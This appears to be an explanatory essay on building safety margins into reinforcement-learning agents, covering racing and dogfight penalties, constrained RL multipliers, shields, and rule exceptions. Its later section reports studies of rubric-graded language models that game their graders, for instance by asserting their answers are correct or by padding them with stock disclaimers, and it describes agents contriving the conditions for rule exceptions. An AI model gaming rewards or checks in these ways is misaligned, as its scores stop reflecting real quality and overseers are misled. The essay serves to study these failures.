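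When the team removed parts of the collision penalties and retrained the agent, test drivers and stewards judged its driving much too unsportsmanlike. Even with the same penalties, agents behaved differently depending on the opponents they trained against. Agents that had met only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents that had met only aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually ended badly, so they kept away and lost. Agents trained against a mixture of well-behaved opponents did best at both avoiding collisions and winning.

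The team also relied on human judgement where the reward fell short. It saved thousands of policies during training, and a committee chose among them using race results, collision counts and videos, then asked test drivers for their opinions. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one afterwards. Gran Turismo Sophy is therefore good evidence that a developer can train an unwritten norm into an agent, but weaker evidence that a reward function alone is enough.

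Later versions kept the combined approach. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists a fixed penalty for any contact and another based on an estimate of fault, and according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), version 2.1 now races people in Gran Turismo 7. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a different agent, which drives from images. It beat a human champion's results but spent more time in collisions. Its developers had picked a version that met a low standard, colliding less than the worst human they had observed.

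### A limit on average violations

Instead of guessing a penalty, a developer can state how much violation she will accept and let training find the penalty. This is constrained reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit, d. The cost might be one for every fight in which the agent comes within 500 feet. The usual method trains the agent to maximise

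reward − λ × (cost − d)

and adjusts λ, called the multiplier, after each round:

new λ = old λ + step size × (cost − d), but never below zero

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". In the dogfight example, let the limit d be 0.1, or one crossing in ten fights. The multiplier starts at zero, so the agent crosses every time and the multiplier rises. Once it passes 0.8, the agent stops crossing, the crossing rate drops below the limit, and the multiplier falls again. It ends up oscillating around 0.8, the figure the developer would otherwise have had to work out herself.

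The circling causes problems in practice. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that costs and multipliers swung up and down throughout training, and that policies along the way often broke the limit. Its remedy is to adjust the multiplier according to the current violation and how fast it is changing, as well as the accumulated total. Even so, a learned multiplier can work better than a guessed one. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), simulated agents with small fixed penalties had high violation costs, and the agent with learned multipliers had the lowest violation rate.

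A more serious problem is that a limit on average cost doesn't cap the cost of any single run. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) show in *BCPPO* that a policy with zero cost in 95% of runs and a cost of L in the rest satisfies an average limit of d whenever 0.05 × L is no more than d. If d is 25, one run in 20 can have a cost of 500.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for this in simulated robots that move among hazards, with a limit of 25 violations per run of up to 1,000 steps. They tested five standard methods on up to three tasks. In the worst tenth of runs, the average number of violations was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these agents also exceeded the limit on average across all runs, so they failed even at what they were trained to do. The clearest example of the loophole is a method that averaged 19 violations across all runs but 139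 in its worst tenth.

The choice of penalty can make this worse. Suppose an agent gets one penalty point for every tenth of a second it spends within 500 feet of another aircraft. Two jets closing head-on at 1,200 mph get about three points before they collide and the fight ends. An agent that flies 490 feet from another aircraft for ten seconds gets 100, so it is penalized far more than one that collides.

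A developer can instead limit the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. For rare disasters this is ten times stricter, because a disaster of a given probability can be only a tenth as large. She can also set d to zero. Anwar and colleagues point out that this turns a soft limit into a hard one. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means no violations. But under the update rule above, the multiplier can then only rise, and if some violations are unavoidable, the agent will eventually behave like the car that pulled off the road.

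Another option is to set a separate penalty weight for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a neural network, but warns that such a network can wrongly penalise safe places near a hazard.

### Blocking the action

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that would cross the margin. It does this regardless of how much the agent could gain from the action. The filter that Air Force researchers flew in the X-62A works this way, and so does a broker's computer that blocks an oversized order.

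Shields are easiest to build when the rule forbids the action itself. To block a sudden change in a drug dose, the program needs only the last dose and the proposed one. Keeping two aircraft 500 feet apart is much harder because the program has to predict where both will be.

In the earlier example of two jets closing at 1,200 mph, a shield that turns one jet away at 9 g has to start the turn when they are about 3,300 feet apart for them to pass 500 feet apart, assuming the other pilot flies straight. If he turns the same way at 3 g, they pass about 330 feet apart, and the shield has failed even though it worked as designed. To allow for his turn, the shield would have to act at about 4,000 feet. The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials had a range of 3,000 feet, so either version would have ended a nose-to-nose attack before the first shot.

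Shields with poor models can do worse than penalties. *GUARD* (2023) compared methods on simulated robots and found that those that replace unsafe actions were generally less safe than those that penalize them using a multiplier. The methods that replace actions had to estimate how unsafe each action was, so the result probably reflects bad estimates more than any flaw in replacing actions.

An agent can also come to rely on a shield. If the shield corrects a dangerous action without reducing the agent's reward, training doesn't discourage that action, and the agent will cross the margin once someone turns the shield off. A small penalty for each correction would reduce this risk.

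### Rules with exceptions

Many margins have exceptions, and an agent may learn to trigger them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of a driverless tram that is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram earns more by waiting at a stop to pick up extra passengers, which makes it late, and then speeding. A shield that enforced the rule as written would allow this. A dosing agent that is allowed to cut a drug quickly only when blood pressure is dangerously high could, in principle, learn to let the pressure rise.

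Alcaraz ranks the agent's goals instead of weighting them. The agent first avoids breaking rules, then avoids relying on exceptions it created, and only then pursues reward. In six small test cases, an agent that simply maximised reward behaved correctly in one, while an agent using the most elaborate ranking did so in all six. Alcaraz designed the cases to represent this problem, so they show that the idea can work but not how often. Strict ranking also acts like an unlimited penalty. Where some risk is unavoidable, the agent would give up any amount of reward to reduce it slightly, unless the developer allows some tolerance.

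### Why a limit needs a buffer

Agents tend to settle at the edge of the limit a developer sets. With d at 0.1, the dogfighting agent does best by crossing in exactly one fight in ten, since it loses 0.8 points for each crossing it gives up. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that when a limit holds the reward down, the best policy lies exactly on the limit. It treats stopping short of the limit as a defect in existing methods and offers a way to move agents up to it.

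A pilot with a 500-foot rule presumably plans to pass somewhat further away because he knows he may misjudge, whereas an agent with the same rule aims for 500 feet. Writing the rule into the agent's training therefore doesn't reproduce the margin that pilots keep.

Aiming for the limit is dangerous whenever the agent's control is imperfect. With a limit of 500 feet, an agent that aims for exactly 500 will come too close half the time if its passing distance is normally distributed around its target. If the standard deviation is 20 feet, the agent has to aim for 562 feet to come too close only once in 1,000 passes, and 595 feet for once in a million. Large errors are more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts, so the buffer should be wider than this calculation gives.

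Designers can add a margin to training in several ways. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) penalizes a robot once it comes within a "danger" distance of an obstacle, which is longer than the distance that counts as a collision. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty that grows as the agent nears the constraint limit, partly because training is often unstable there.

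A developer can also train to a stricter limit than the one she needs. Tetteh and Fleming found that this brought even the worst tenth of runs within the real limit on two tasks where simulated robots had to move without exceeding a set speed, though they tried it only once per setting. The stricter limit failed among dense hazards, where the robots' reward fell to almost nothing and their worst runs still exceeded five times the real limit.

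### Written standards for language models

No simulator can measure whether a piece of advice was careful, so developers of language models write the standard in words and have another model grade the answers. In Constitutional AI, an early method from 2022, the standard was one fixed list of principles. Newer methods use separate criteria for each question, called a rubric, and turn the grades into a reward:

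reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) ÷ total weight

Suppose answers to a question about taking a patient off norepinephrine are graded on three criteria. Advising small steps is worth 5 points, mentioning blood pressure checks is worth 3, and not recommending a sudden stop is worth 2. An answer that recommends small steps and regular checks, but gives a schedule that ends with a sudden stop from a high dose, still scores 8 out of 10.

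Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model this way on medical and science questions. The training produced some real improvement. With a strong grader, the medical model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors, was still rising when training ended. With a weak grader, the score peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain.

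Late in training, 65% of the credit the weak grader newly gave for medical criteria was unanimously rejected by three stronger models, up from 39% at the start. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The other problem was in the criteria, and a better grader did not solve it. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged using the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded avoiding something. The trained model got better at the first kind of criterion and very slightly worse at the second.

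This imbalance is bad for safety margins, because a margin mostly consists of things not to do. Even criteria about safety can reward the wrong thing. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy "advises the user to consult a healthcare provider" with a stock disclaimer, without considering the danger.

Two other papers from 2026 confirm that models learn to produce what the grader rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats a grade as true quality plus the grader's biases plus noise, so training can raise the grade by exploiting the biases, without improving quality. In *OPD Before RL*, models learned to assert that their answers were correct, and the grader often accepted these claims. When the researchers instructed the grader not to give credit for such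 claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Fixes so far are modest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which raised scores from a stronger grader by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and 7% on a research test. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. Repair seems more promising for margins, because leaving out criteria at random can't add one that nobody wrote.

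Mahmoud and colleagues used language models as judges and ran each training setup only once. More importantly, these studies measure what a model writes, not what it does with a hospital pump or a company's files. The honesty training that nearly halved insider trading by teams of agents is more direct evidence about conduct.

### What does keeping a margin cost?

The measured loss in performance from adding a margin depends on whether the score includes the penalty. Suppose a penalty of 1 keeps the dogfighting agent outside 500 feet. Its win rate falls from 90% to 50%, which lowers its score by 0.8 points a fight. If the developer includes the penalty in the score, the old behaviour scores −0.2 and the new behaviour scores zero, so the margin appears to have improved performance. Both calculations are correct, but only the first shows how much performance the agent gave up. Including the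 penalties had the opposite effect for the retrained AI Clinician, because the deductions lowered its score.

Race points are a better measure because they don't include the collision penalties used in training. Gran Turismo Sophy was trained with those penalties and still won 104–52. We don't know whether a more aggressive version would have won by more, because none raced the human team and the stewards would have slowed it down.

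The speed-limit tasks in Tetteh and Fleming's study also allow a comparison on reward alone. The table compares a method that penalises the worst predicted outcomes with a standard multiplier method. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. The cost limit was 25.

| Simulated robot | Method aimed at the worst outcomes | Standard multiplier method |
|---|---|---|
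| HalfCheetah | 2,868, cost 0 | 3,255, cost 597 |
| Hopper | 2,877, cost 1 | 1,164, cost 97 |
| Ant | 2,656, cost 1 | 2,909, cost 6 |
| Walker2d | 1,617, cost 11 | 1,273, cost 7 |

On HalfCheetah, keeping to the limit seems to reduce the reward by 12%, but the standard method's three training runs varied so much that the difference means little. On Hopper, the agent that kept to the limit also earned more than twice as much reward. Safety and reward did not trade off consistently here, perhaps because differences in how well each method learned the task outweighed the effect of the limit. An agent trained with no limit would have been a better comparison.

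Keeping a margin probably reduces performance only slightly when there is a safe way to do the job, but much more when the hazard lies across the route. The robots among dense hazards fit this explanation, since their rare safe runs usually achieved little.

An agent can also outperform people while staying within a limit. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) report higher average reward and lower average cost than a human baseline in several settings of the HASARD benchmark. These averages don't rule out a few very bad runs.

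Little is known about how much a safety margin reduces performance outside simulators. DARPA has not released the X-62A's win rate, the sepsis agent may never have had the advantage it appeared to lose, and Opus 4.8's lower balance in the vending business had several causes besides better conduct.

When developers use a multiplier, its final value estimates how much reward a slightly looser limit would add. In the dogfight example it settles around 0.8, so allowing crossings in 11% of fights instead of 10% would gain about 0.008 points a fight. The estimate applies only to small changes in the limit, and it is only as reliable as the simulator that produced it.
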